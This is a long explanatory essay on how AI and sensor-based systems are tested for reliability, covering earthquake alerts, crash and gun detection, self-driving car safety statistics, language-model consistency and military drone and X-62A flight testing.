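On 6 February 2023, two earthquakes killed more than 55,000 people in south-east Türkiye. The first, at 04:17, had a magnitude of 7.8, but Google's earthquake warning system estimated it at 4.5 to 4.9, according to the BBC's *Google failed to warn 10 million of Turkey earthquake severity*. A magnitude 7.8 earthquake releases about 22,000 times as much energy as a 4.9. The system sent only 469 Take Action alerts for the first earthquake. About half a million people received a Be Aware alert, which would not have woken someone whose phone was on "do not disturb". For the second earthquake, later that day, the system sent 8,158 Take Action alerts.

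Google's researchers attributed their system's failure to limitations in its detection algorithms, and the sensors probably weren't the main problem. *Smartphones enabled up to 58 s strong-shaking warning* reports that Earthquake Network, a separate system based on a phone app, gave some places up to 58 seconds' warning of strong shaking in the same 7.8 earthquake.

The researchers changed the algorithm and ran the first earthquake through it again. The simulation produced 10 million Take Action alerts, with up to 35 seconds of warning, and 67 million Be Aware alerts. That shows how many warnings people missed, but it isn't an independent test of the fix, because the researchers already knew the right answer for this earthquake when they changed the algorithm. According to the BBC, Google said in 2023 that the system had "performed well", and the full details took more than two years to appear.

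#### A later test near Istanbul

In April 2025 a magnitude 6.2 earthquake struck under the Sea of Marmara. Mousavi and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, report that the system detected it in 5.3 seconds and alerted more than 16 million phones. They calculate that Be Aware alerts gave a timely warning to areas containing 90% of the people who experienced at least weak shaking, with 99% precision.

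Take Action did much worse. The final magnitude estimate of 6.04 was only 0.16 too low, less than the system's typical error for a first estimate, but this made the alert area too small and left it mostly offshore. About 8 million people experienced moderate or stronger shaking, but the alert covered only 117,000 of them, and it reached them 7 to 18 seconds after that shaking had arrived. Many had already received Be Aware. Mousavi and colleagues point out that this helped because the earthquake happened around midday, and that at night Be Aware would not have woken most people.

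The alerts can also disturb the sensors. *A statistical approach to crowdsourced smartphone-based earthquake early warning systems* (2015) found two false alarms in early data from the Earthquake Network app, probably because people picked up their phones when notified of a real earthquake. Mousavi and colleagues suspect a related effect in 2025, when Google's system estimated a magnitude of only 4.1 for an aftershock that came two minutes after the main earthquake, and sent no alert. Other agencies put the magnitude between 4.7 and 5.9. People handling their phones may have left fewer available to detect the aftershock, although leftover waves from the first earthquake also obscured the signal.

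Google has since expanded the system from 98 countries and regions to more than 200, and it has delivered over a billion alerts (Kerns, 2026, *Android's Earthquake Alerts System is getting smarter*). By Google's count, it alerted 11.4 million people to an earthquake in Venezuela in June 2026 (Nield, 2026, *Got an Android phone?*). In Harvard EPS's *When the Earth shook, phones saved lives* (2026), Mousavi describes videos in which the alert sounds 20 or 30 seconds before the shaking. These videos are good evidence that some people got a useful warning, but people are more likely to post a video when the alert worked.

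### When no other sensor can confirm the alarm

Unlike an earthquake, which shakes thousands of phones, a car crash may involve only one. Apple's Crash Detection, introduced in 2022, uses motion sensors and other data from a phone or watch to recognise a severe crash. If the owner doesn't respond to a warning within about 20 seconds, the device calls the emergency services.

A skier's fall can produce sensor readings much like those from a crash, and a skier with a phone under several layers of clothing may not notice the countdown before it calls for help. The New York Times reported in February 2023 that the emergency call centre for Summit County, Colorado, which has several ski resorts, had received 185 automated crash calls between 13 and 22 January. That is a tiny number for a product on millions of devices, and Apple's average false-alarm rate could have been excellent, but the calls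 all reached one small centre, whose dispatchers had to check each one while answering real emergencies. Apple adjusted the feature in software updates that winter.

#### Gun detection in Baltimore County

AI gun detection has the same difficulty, because often only one camera has a clear view. Baltimore County Public Schools in Maryland began using Omnilert's software in 2023 to look for visible guns in its security footage. The district's *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) lists over 7,000 cameras, while The Baltimore Banner gives 9,500, citing a report by Maryland's inspector general for education. If software made one decision a second on each of 7,000 cameras, even a false-alarm rate of one in a million decisions would produce about 600 false alarms a day.

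People therefore check what the software flags. Omnilert's monitoring staff look first and forward some alerts to the district, whose safety staff cancel them or call the police. *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) reports that the inspector general found the monitoring service had filtered out 96% of flagged objects. Of the alerts that reached the district between November 2023 and November 2025, fewer than 1% required telling the police. Together, these figures mean that fewer than one in 2,500 flagged objects led to a justified call to the police.

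On 20 October 2025, the software flagged a student outside Kenwood High School who had been eating a bag of crisps. The inspector general concluded that the position and movement of the student's hand and the object's reflective surface had set off the alert. Omnilert's staff forwarded the alert at 7:04 p.m., and by 7:06 the district's safety staff and a police representative had cancelled it.

But fifteen people, including the school's principal, had received the alert. The Baltimore Banner reports that the principal opened the video from a text message, enlarged the image and missed the cancellation. At 7:17 the principal called the school's police officer, who called the local precinct because it was after hours. Police arrived at 7:23 with guns drawn and handcuffed the student.

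The people responsible for checking the alert made the right decision within two minutes. The failure came from a notification system that sent the unverified alert to people who weren't supposed to act on it, in a format that made the cancellation easy to miss. The inspector general recommended reviewing how many people receive alerts, having everyone view them in the same app, and training staff and police twice a year. According to the inspector general's report, covered in WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*, the district also loses control of an alert once the police are involved. A cancellation therefore has to reach everyone who got the original alert.

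Four students sued Omnilert, the county, school officials and police officers in November 2026 (Griffith, 2026, *Students sue Baltimore County schools after AI weapons detection mistook chips*; Matthews). They allege that more than 99% of alerts were false positives. The inspector general's finding is narrower, because an alert that didn't need the police might still have shown a replica gun or something else worth checking. The students also allege that the software gave the Kenwood image a 90% probability of showing a gun. One error at that score doesn't show that the model is miscalibrated, since a well-calibrated model would be wrong on one in ten such images. But so few alerts needed the police that the district should check whether the scores are calibrated.

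Omnilert also faces a lawsuit over a fatal shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville in January 2025, where its software allegedly failed to detect the shooter's handgun. No court has yet established that claim.

### Too few people to check the alarms

Every weapon detection system in use in Maryland's schools requires a person to verify each alert, according to the Maryland Center for School Safety's *Study on Detecting Deadly Weapons in Public Middle and High Schools* (2025). The study surveyed all 24 of the state's school systems and found that staffing was the main barrier to adoption for most of them. Baltimore County allocates $560,000 a year just for Omnilert's monitoring service.

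The work of checking alarms grows quickly with scale. If a checker needs 30 seconds per alarm, the 86,400 daily false alarms from a million sensors take 720 hours, or 90 eight-hour shifts, every day. Each checker would check about 960 alarms per shift and see a real event only once every nine or ten shifts. Someone who dismisses thousands of false alarms in a row will probably come to expect the next one to be false, so the whole system's detection rate may be much lower than the model's.

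A team with too few people to check every alarm can rank alarms by confidence and look at the highest first. This works only if real events score high, and rare or unusual ones may not. The team can also combine evidence before involving a person, for example by waiting for an object to appear in several frames. But successive frames from the same camera share its angle and lighting, so they are much less independent than frames from two cameras in different places.

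### What goes wrong inside a large fleet

All these calculations assume identical sensors that never break, but the phones, cameras and radars in a real fleet come from different makers and years. *On-Site Earthquake Early Warning Using Smartphones* describes testing a classifier on five phones after developing it around one of them, an LG Stylus. The classifier worked on phones whose sensors were about as noisy as the Stylus's or less noisy. On a noisier model, the Asus Zenfone Selfie, it mistook many ordinary movements for earthquakes until the researchers built a version for that phone. A fleet's owner therefore needs to measure performance for each type of device, because good results on a common type can hide bad results on a rare one when they are combined.

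A few faulty sensors can also cause most of the false alarms. If 100 sensors out of a million each raise a false alarm every minute, they produce 144,000 a day, more than all the healthy ones together. Engineers can find these fairly easily by tracking each sensor's alarm rate. A dead sensor or a camera with a dirty lens is harder to find because it raises no alarms, just like a working sensor when nothing is happening. Regular test signals help reveal these faults. Comparing a sensor with its neighbours can also reveal drift, but not if they all drift together, as they might in cold weather.

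Networks also lose and delay data, often just after an event, when many people are using them. A server has to decide how long to wait, and it shouldn't treat missing data as a sign that nothing happened. Android phones report when they are available, so Google's servers can distinguish a phone that detected no shaking from one that was switched off. The length of the time window matters too. During the 2025 aftershocks near Istanbul, a magnitude 5.0 aftershock came 22 seconds after a magnitude 4.5 one. The system recorded the triggers from both within the same minute and failed to identify the larger earthquake as a separate event.

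Combining sensors also depends on accurate clocks. A P-wave moving at 6 km per second covers 3 km in half a second, so a half-second clock error can shift an earthquake's estimated position by as much as the system's median location error in the 2025 case. With cameras or radars, clock errors can make one moving vehicle look like two.

Sending everything to a central computer would avoid some of these problems but would take too much network capacity. A million cameras at 2 megabits per second would produce 2 terabits per second. Designers usually put a small model on the device and a larger one on the server, which receives only what the first model flags. The larger model can remove false alarms but can't detect events that the device never sent. If each model detects 95% of the events it receives, the two together detect about 90%.

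At this scale, rare hardware faults become routine. Some processor cores occasionally produce a wrong result without reporting an error. *Cores that don't count* (Hochschild et al., 2021) reports that Google found a few such cores per several thousand machines. A prototype on one computer would probably never have this problem, but operators of a large fleet should repeat some calculations on different machines and compare the results.

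A small mistake in a software update can become a common-cause failure across the whole fleet. In July 2024 a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. A bad update to a recognition model may do less visible damage, because the devices keep running but give worse answers. The experiments on underspecification showed that a retrained model can match the old one's test score and still behave differently on unfamiliar inputs.

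As a precaution, engineers usually send an update to a small part of the fleet first. With 1% of the million sensors, a version that raises ten times as many false alarms would produce about 360 an hour instead of 36, and engineers would notice quickly. But those 10,000 sensors would encounter a real event only once every ten days, so if the update cut the detection rate from 95% to 80%, it might take more than a year to find out. Engineers can test for this before release by running recordings of past events through the new version, as Google did with the 2023 earthquake, if they have recordings of the rare and severe events as well as the common ones.

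## How much testing would show that a system is reliable enough?

Fifty-nine trials without a failure show, with 95% confidence, that a system works at least 95% of the time. Showing that it fails no more than once in a billion uses takes about 3 billion trials without a failure. When a system must almost never fail, developers have to add other evidence to their tests, such as simulations or crash records from vehicles already in service.

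### The failure-free test

Suppose a system fails with probability *p* on each use. If the uses are independent, the probability of completing *n* of them without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To claim with confidence *C* that the failure probability is at most *p*, testers need a run so long that a system failing with probability *p* would complete it no more than 1 − *C* of the time:

(1 − *p*)^*n* ≤ 1 − *C*, so *n* ≥ ln(1 − *C*) / ln(1 − *p*).

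Showing 95% reliability at 95% confidence takes ln(0.05) / ln(0.95) = 58.4 trials, rounded up to 59. Showing 99% reliability takes 299 trials, and 99.9% takes 2,995.

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, and ln(0.05) is close to −3, so *n* is about 3/*p*. Equivalently, after *n* trials without a failure, testers can say with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

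By this rule, a perfect score on a test set of 100,000 examples shows only that the error rate is below about 1 in 33,000, which is a long way from 1 in a billion.

Good systems can also fail this test. A system that is 99% reliable has only a 55% chance of completing 59 trials without a failure, even though the requirement is 95% reliability. Testers can allow one failure, but they then need 93 trials, and they have to choose the rule before testing starts. If they extend the test after each failure until the result looks acceptable, their real confidence is lower than the figure they report.

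### What the formula assumes

The trials have to resemble real use. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another. They knew of no way to convert a reliability figure for one environment into one for another. The WILDS results suggest that the problem is at least as bad for recognition models.

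Failures also have to be independent. The million-sensor fleet in the previous section needed a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 10 billion, and showing that it meets this rate would take 30 billion decisions without a false alarm. The fleet makes that many decisions in about eight hours, but they would all come from the same day's weather and the same million scenes.

A test set of *n* images in groups of *m* is worth roughly *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*) independent images, where *ρ* is the correlation between results within a group. This formula comes from survey statistics. For example, 100,000 video frames from 50 flights, with a correlation of 0.1 within each flight, are worth only about 500 independent images.

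Finally, the system must not change during the test or afterwards. This is a serious difficulty for AI products, whose developers update them often.

### How many miles must a self-driving car drive?

In 2013, 32,719 people died on US roads, about 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they are no more deadly than human drivers. The failure-free formula gives about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

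Measuring the death rate to within 20% of its true value takes far longer, because it requires about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. Testing for less serious outcomes takes much less driving. Human drivers had 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles in 2013, so about 4 million miles without an injury would show that a car injures people no more often than human drivers do.

Strictly speaking, a software update resets the count to zero, because the old version drove those miles. Waymo, the largest US robotaxi company, had logged just over 220 million driverless miles by March 2026, according to Quartz (2026), and 271.3 million by June, according to Waymo. A version used throughout those three months would have accumulated about 50 million miles, less than a fifth of what the formula requires.

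In practice, miles driven before an update still provide some evidence of reliability, because most updates change only a small part of the software. But Littlewood and Strigini note that a bad fix can make a system less reliable by any amount, and that running the software for a long time without a failure seems to be the only way to become confident in a fix. It is especially hard to tell what an update left unchanged in a neural network, because retraining can change every coefficient.

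### Can testing show very high reliability?

Civil aircraft systems must meet a target of fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. This is stricter than necessary for a single aircraft, but Littlewood and Strigini cite a calculation that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft meeting the target would still have about a 10% chance of such a failure in 30 years.

NASA researchers Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that no practical test could show that a system has only a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system would run for an average of 10 billion hours before failing, so even with 10,000 copies running at once, testers would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

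One response is to fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate from the trend in failure probability. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment, in which one program's failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the developers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

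Littlewood and Strigini found the same diminishing returns in data from a command-and-control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total testing time increased almost twelvefold, but the estimated average time to the next failure increased less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures show up early. The remaining ones are harder to find, and fixing them improves reliability less.

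Butler and Finelli accept that testing can work for a system that makes decisions rarely but can be tested quickly. If it makes one decision a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected testing time in their example falls from 1.14 million years to 1.3 years. Recognition models can be tested quickly because many processors can run through recorded images at once. But somebody has to label those images correctly, and labelling 3 billion at one per second would take 95 years of non-stop work. Most collections of that size also contain many near-duplicates.

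### Adding evidence from before the test

Engineers usually know something about a system before they test it. They may have built similar ones or proved that parts of the design are correct. They can use Bayesian statistics to combine this prior evidence with test results.

In Littlewood and Strigini's version, two numbers, *a* and *b*, describe the assessor's beliefs about the failure rate before the test. After *t*₀ hours without a failure, the probability that the system will run for another *t* hours without one is

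((*b* + *t*₀) / (*b* + *t*₀ + *t*))^*a*.

An assessor with no prior evidence can use *a* = 1 and *b* = 0. After 1,000 hours without a failure, the system has a 50% chance of lasting another 1,000. With *a* = 1, *b* has the same effect as assuming that the system had already run for *b* hours without a failure before the test. If the assessor sets *b* to a million, a 1,000-hour test raises the total to 1,001,000, so nearly all the confidence comes from the assumed hours.

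A good track record can't justify such a large credit. If a development method has produced a sufficiently reliable product ten times out of ten, and the assessor had no earlier opinion of the method, the probability that its next product will also be reliable enough is 11/12, or about 92%. That leaves about an 8% chance that the new product misses its target.

Even a small doubt about a reliability claim can greatly weaken it. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) starts from the fact that people can rarely be certain of such claims. Suppose an expert is 99% sure that a system fails less than once in 100,000 uses, but has no idea how often it fails if that is wrong. In the worst case, there is a 1% chance that the system always fails, so the expert can safely claim only a failure probability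 of about 1 in 100 per use.

Ashmore (2014), of the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, is more optimistic. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all, and that they may miss chances to reduce risk if they merely follow a standard. This is compatible with the older papers, which accept that testing can demonstrate modest levels of reliability.

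British nuclear guidance from the early 1990s told assessors never to assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, a level that about 30,000 failure-free trials can demonstrate. If a plant needs to be safer than that, its designers have to add a separate safety mechanism. The same approach seems sensible for AI, although a second model trained on similar data may well fail on the same inputs as the first.

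### Simulation and testing the dangerous cases

Most miles of driving are uneventful, so they provide little information about crashes. Testers can save a lot of effort by concentrating on dangerous situations. They can calculate the overall failure rate by multiplying how often each situation occurs by how often the system fails in it, then adding the results for all situations.

For example, suppose a pedestrian steps in front of a car once every 100,000 miles. If the car handles 3,000 such cases without a collision, its failure rate in them is below about 1 in 1,000, or less than one such collision per 100 million miles. Showing this by ordinary driving would take 300 million miles.

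Waymo used this kind of evidence when its cars had covered few miles without a driver. After the first million, which included two collisions serious enough for a police report, Waymo (2023) supported its safety claims with reconstructions of fatal crashes and tests of how well its cars avoided collisions.

The savings depend on having a complete list of situations and knowing how often each one occurs. A simulated pedestrian also has to move and appear to the sensors much as a real one would. These tests are very useful for known dangers but provide little evidence about situations missing from the list.

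### Waymo's record

Waymo now has enough miles for a direct comparison with human drivers. It takes human crashes from police reports in the areas where it operates, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its own cars drive most. It counts its own crashes regardless of who was at fault. These are its results for 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026:

| Crash outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
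|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The last row represents about 3 crashes, compared with 58 expected from human drivers. With so few crashes, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%, but chance can't plausibly explain the whole difference. At the national rate, human drivers would cause only about three deaths over this distance, so there is still too little data to conclude much about fatal crashes. The total distance is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but it covers many software versions, and their figure applies only if nobody dies.

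Several choices in the comparison could favour Waymo. About 32% of injury crashes go unreported to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for this. Without the adjustment, the reduction would still be about 74%. The human figures also include drunk and tired drivers. Waymo says it can't compare its crash rate with that of sober, attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles those drivers travel.

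Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, independently compared driverless cars with human drivers for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers. They read the crash reports companies filed from 2021 to 2024 and kept only those an ordinary driver would probably have reported to the police. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo's cars had 68% fewer such crashes per mile than human drivers over about 50 million driverless miles. The difference ranged from 76% fewer in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where Waymo had driven relatively little.

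The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that the institute's study covers no freeway driving, where human drivers have 22% of their police-reported crashes. It also notes that robotaxis often drive empty, which leaves fewer people who could be injured. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger. But empty seats can't explain why Waymo's cars have 93% fewer crashes that injure pedestrians, or why the institute found fewer crashes of all kinds.

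Together, these results are strong evidence that Waymo's cars are safer than the average human driver on the city streets where they operate. The evidence doesn't cover driving in snow, which is rare in all of those cities, or other companies, which don't publish their driverless mileage.

Waymo decides whether a new software version is ready by using a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the version poses no unreasonable risk. It doesn't use these crash statistics for that decision because they arrive only after release.

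#### The school-bus fault

US drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In October 2025 the road safety regulator NHTSA opened an investigation after a Waymo car in Georgia failed to stop properly. The cars usually recognised that they should stop. But according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), in certain circumstances they set off again while the lights were still flashing or the arm was still out.

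Waymo updated the software on 17 November and said it believed its cars now handled school buses better than human drivers. But Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Austin's school district told NHTSA of five more incidents that month, after Waymo said it had made updates to fix the problem. In December Waymo issued a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. The NTSB, which investigates US transport accidents, is examining further incidents in Austin on 12 and 14 January 2026. Koopman's *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* concludes that the recall did not fully fix the problem.

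School Bus Fleet reports that officials told local media human drivers commit the vast majority of Austin's thousands of school-bus violations. But there are far more human drivers than Waymo cars, so this doesn't show which group commits more violations per bus encountered.

None of this would appear in Waymo's crash rates unless a car hit something. A system can have an excellent average record and still make the same dangerous mistake repeatedly in one uncommon situation. The fix should also be tested by counting encounters with stopped buses rather than overall mileage. To show with 95% confidence that the updated cars wrongly pass fewer than 1 in 1,000 stopped buses, Waymo would need about 3,000 such encounters with no violations.

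### Language models that give different answers

A language model usually chooses each word partly at random, so it may answer a question correctly once and wrongly the next time. A model that always fails the same 10% of questions would average the same score as one that has a 10% chance of failing each question.

Researchers therefore use two further measures. The first, pass@*k*, is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and it shows what a model is capable of. The second, pass^*k*, is the probability that all *k* succeed, which matters more when nobody checks the answers. If testers run a question *n* times and get *c* correct answers, they can estimate both by counting combinations:

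pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*) and pass^*k* = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*).

A system that gives five correct answers in six tries, for instance, has a single-try score of 83%. Its estimated chance of at least one success in four tries is 100%, but its estimated chance of four successes in a row is only 33%.

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, applied these measures to 544 questions that are easy for people, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four close variants. The researchers, who work at Google, asked 18 models each question six times and estimated how often a model would answer all four variants correctly four times each, or 16 times in a row. Results for four of the models were:

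| Model | Single try (%) | At least one of 16 (%) | All 16 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8 | 100.0 | 92.4 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6 | 100.0 | 80.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2 | 99.3 | 63.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7 | 98.8 | 18.6 |

The five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single try but averaged 86% when they had to answer a question correctly on all 16 tries. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors had been spread evenly and independently across the questions, it would have scored about 70% on the 16-try measure. Its actual score was much higher because it failed consistently on a few questions and almost never on the rest.

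Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong all six times, and the rest from questions it sometimes got right. Asking several times and taking the most common answer can help with the second group, but not with questions the model always gets wrong. Using another company's model as a check may not help either, because different models often failed on the same variant. In one family of four variants, 15 of the 18 models failed on one variant but rarely on the other three.

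Visual mistakes accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, which matters for anyone using these models on camera images. More reasoning did little to prevent them. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high increased its score for 16 correct answers from 55% to 98% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 67% to 70% on visual ones.

The researchers deliberately chose questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, so these scores don't estimate how often the models fail in ordinary use. Individual volunteers answered 91% of the original questions correctly, fewer than the best models did, but nobody tested how consistent the volunteers were. Six runs also provide little evidence about any single question. By the failure-free formula, six correct answers out of six show only that the chance of a wrong answer is below 39%.

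#### Agents

Kelly and colleagues left out agents, models that use software tools to carry out tasks over many steps, so that the results would reflect the models alone. Consistency matters even more for agents because errors can accumulate. If a task has 100 steps, each with an independent 99% chance of success, and any error ruins the result, the agent will complete the task only 37% of the time. Real agents sometimes correct an error and sometimes build on it, so testers have to measure success on whole tasks instead of multiplying the success rates of separate steps.

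The failure-free formula also applies to whole tasks. Showing that an agent completes 99% of them takes 299 runs without a failure, and the runs have to cover the range of tasks users will give it, because repeating one task 299 times provides evidence only about that task. Testers also need to restore files, accounts and databases to their original state before each run, or one run may affect the next.

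Customers often don't control when the model behind an agent changes. While Kelly and colleagues were preparing their study, Google retired Gemini 3.5 Flash and began redirecting its requests to Gemini 3.6 Flash. Any customer who had tested the first model would have had to start testing again with the second.

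## What does a testing programme consist of?

A testing programme checks the data, the model, the complete system and the people who use it. Each check can find faults that the others miss, and testers have to repeat much of the work whenever the model changes.

A surveillance drone that finds vehicles in live video shows how the stages fit together. *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (Seif, Sonanis, Freeman and colleagues, 2024) describes a small system of this kind, in which a detection model draws a box around each vehicle, a tracking program follows the vehicle from frame to frame, and a mapping program converts its position in the image to a position on the ground.

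### Why can't testers try everything?

Engineers can test an ordinary aircraft at several speeds and altitudes and assume that its behaviour changes smoothly in between, except where physics tells them otherwise, such as near the speed of sound. The Department of Defense explains in its 2025 guidebook on developmental testing that testers of machine learning can't assume smooth changes or use physics to predict the exceptions. A tiny change in an input can greatly change the output, and weak spots can occur anywhere in the range of conditions, not only at its edges. A detector that works at altitudes of 300 and 500 metres might fail at 400, and retraining might move the weak spot.

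Testing every combination of conditions isn't practical. Ten conditions, such as light, weather and altitude, with four settings each, give about a million combinations (4^10). Flying each one for ten minutes would take 20 years.

Engineers can sometimes prove mathematically that a model will never produce a dangerous output. But one proof tool the department cites handled a network of 10,000 neurons, orders of magnitude smaller than a large language model.

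The department recommends measuring average and worst-case performance separately. Testers estimate the average from a planned spread of conditions. They search for the worst cases by using each result to choose the next test, moving towards conditions where the model does badly.

### Checking the data and scoring the model

Testers start with verification, which means checking that the data's labels and formats are correct and that nobody has tampered with the data. Validation means checking that the data suit the mission. Accurately labelled daytime images would pass verification but fail validation for a drone that has to fly at night.

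Two people can label the same sample independently to estimate roughly how many labels are wrong. When testers split the data into training and test sets, they should also keep all the frames from one flight in the same set. Neighbouring frames are almost identical, so dividing them between the sets would inflate the score.

The balance of the data also matters. If nearly every training image contains a vehicle, the model may learn to report vehicles in empty fields. The department calls this "giraffing", after models that report giraffes where there are none because giraffes were too common in the training data.

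Data checks can't show what the model will learn, so testers next score it on held-out images and break the results down by condition. Suppose it finds 95% of 9,000 vehicles filmed by day and 55% of 1,000 filmed at night. Its overall detection rate is 91%, even though it misses 45% of the vehicles filmed at night. Seif and colleagues plotted their detector's errors by position in the frame and found that most were near the edges. This matters for a drone because new vehicles usually enter the picture there.

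The score also has to reflect what users need. The department gives the example of a chemical-attack detector whose developers are rewarded only for catching attacks. Training would then push the false-alarm rate up, possibly until the detector was unusable.

Testers can break down results only by conditions that somebody recorded. If nobody noted which roads were wet, a weakness on wet roads will stay hidden in the average.

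### Stress tests and combinations of conditions

Testers next run stress tests with deliberately worse input. Seif and colleagues used the original video and two blurred versions, as well as footage from two drones with different cameras. Testers can also add noise or artificial haze in small steps and record when the detection rate falls below the requirement. This gives operators a practical limit, such as a minimum visibility.

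Some stress tests don't need labels. If testers shift an image 20 pixels to the left, the model's boxes around the vehicles should move 20 pixels too. If they darken it slightly, the number of vehicles it detects should stay the same. This is called metamorphic testing, and it is useful when labelling is slow or expensive. But it only finds inconsistent answers, so a model that always mistakes a certain shed for a truck would pass.

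Artificial haze may also differ from real haze in ways that affect the model. Given the results on underspecification, a good score with blur is weak evidence that the detector works in rain.

Some problems can also arise only when conditions combine, as with region and year for the satellite images in WILDS. Ten conditions with four settings each have about a million combinations, but testers can look for such problems without trying them all. The ten conditions form 45 pairs, and each pair has 16 combinations of settings, which makes 720 in total. A single flight tests 45 of these, so a few dozen well-chosen flights can cover all 720.

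This method can miss a fault that appears only when three conditions occur together, such as low sun, a wet road and high altitude. Testing each pair of conditions once also gives little idea of how often the detector fails under that pair. Estimating that failure rate requires the larger samples calculated earlier.

### Simulation and real hardware

Testers can't make it snow at dusk, but they can simulate those conditions. They then need evidence that the detector behaves the same way in the simulator as it does outdoors.

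One way to get this evidence is to fly the drone in a sample of conditions, recreate those flights in the simulator and compare the results for each vehicle. Comparing averages isn't enough. If the detector finds 80% of vehicles in the real flights and 82% in the simulated ones, the two sets of results would agree on about 69% of individual vehicles even if they were unrelated (0.80 × 0.82 + 0.20 × 0.18). A simulator with no more agreement than that can't predict which vehicles the detector will miss.

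The Department of Defense says the most realistic simulations run the system's actual software in real time, and that using different software or processors could miss important failures. It also warns that a simulator may omit details of real images because people don't notice them, even though they affect the model. Live tests in some conditions can't validate a simulator for others where the system might behave very differently, so a simulator that matches real flights in rain and haze may still be inaccurate for snow.

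Engineers next play recorded video through the drone's own computer on a bench and measure the computer's speed, temperature and power use. This can reveal faults unrelated to recognition. For example, if a drone flies at 20 metres per second and the software matches each image with the drone's position half a second later, every vehicle on the map will be 10 metres out of place. Test flights then add vibration, real weather and unreliable radio links. But engineers usually run these flights, and the vehicles they film may make no effort to hide.

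### The X-62A flight tests

The X-62A is a modified F-16 fighter that the US Air Force uses to test AI pilots. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, used it in its Air Combat Evolution programme to test AI agents in dogfights (close-range fights between aircraft). According to *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), teams had to test their software in a simulation, then in one that included real hardware, before it could fly the aircraft.

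AI agents from DARPA and the Air Force Research Laboratory first flew the X-62A in December 2022, making 12 test flights in 16 days. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports no major problems but some differences from the simulations. The laboratory's engineers could update an agent using data from one flight and fly the new version within hours.

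DefenseScoop (2024) reports that DARPA's programme made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over those flights. That is an average of nearly 5,000 lines per flight. The team began with defensive manoeuvres and worked up to nose-to-nose engagements with a crewed F-16, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. Safety pilots aboard the X-62A could switch off the AI but never had to during the dogfights.

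The programme is a good example of finding and fixing problems through repeated flights, but it doesn't show that the AI is reliable. Even if the same software had made all 21 flights without a failure, testers could be 95% confident only that its failure rate was below about 13% per flight.

As of May 2025, the tests also left out much of real combat, including real-world sensors, contested environments and uncooperative opponents. Testing with real-world sensors has since begun. Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* describes tests in April 2026 in which an AI agent used live infrared data to intercept another aircraft. The agent made 27 intercepts in eight flights, according to DefenseScoop.

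Simulation still provides nearly all of an agent's experience. Army Recognition's *U.S. Air Force's X-62A Aircraft Hosts Lockheed Martin's Tactical AI* describes a missile-evasion agent that trained on billions of simulated missions. Its live evaluation covered just over 100 test points, which are individual planned manoeuvres or measurements. An error in the simulator could therefore affect far more of what the agent learned than live tests could check.

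### Typical users, silent running and staged release

User trials measure how many vehicles analysts find with and without the detector, how long they take, and whether they know when to doubt the detector. The Department of Defense recommends assessing training with representative users rather than engineers, contractors or hand-picked "golden" crews.

DARPA studied trust in AI pilots by fitting training jets with sensors that recorded the physical responses of the people on board. But those people were Air Force test pilots, who are probably better than most pilots at judging an unfamiliar system.

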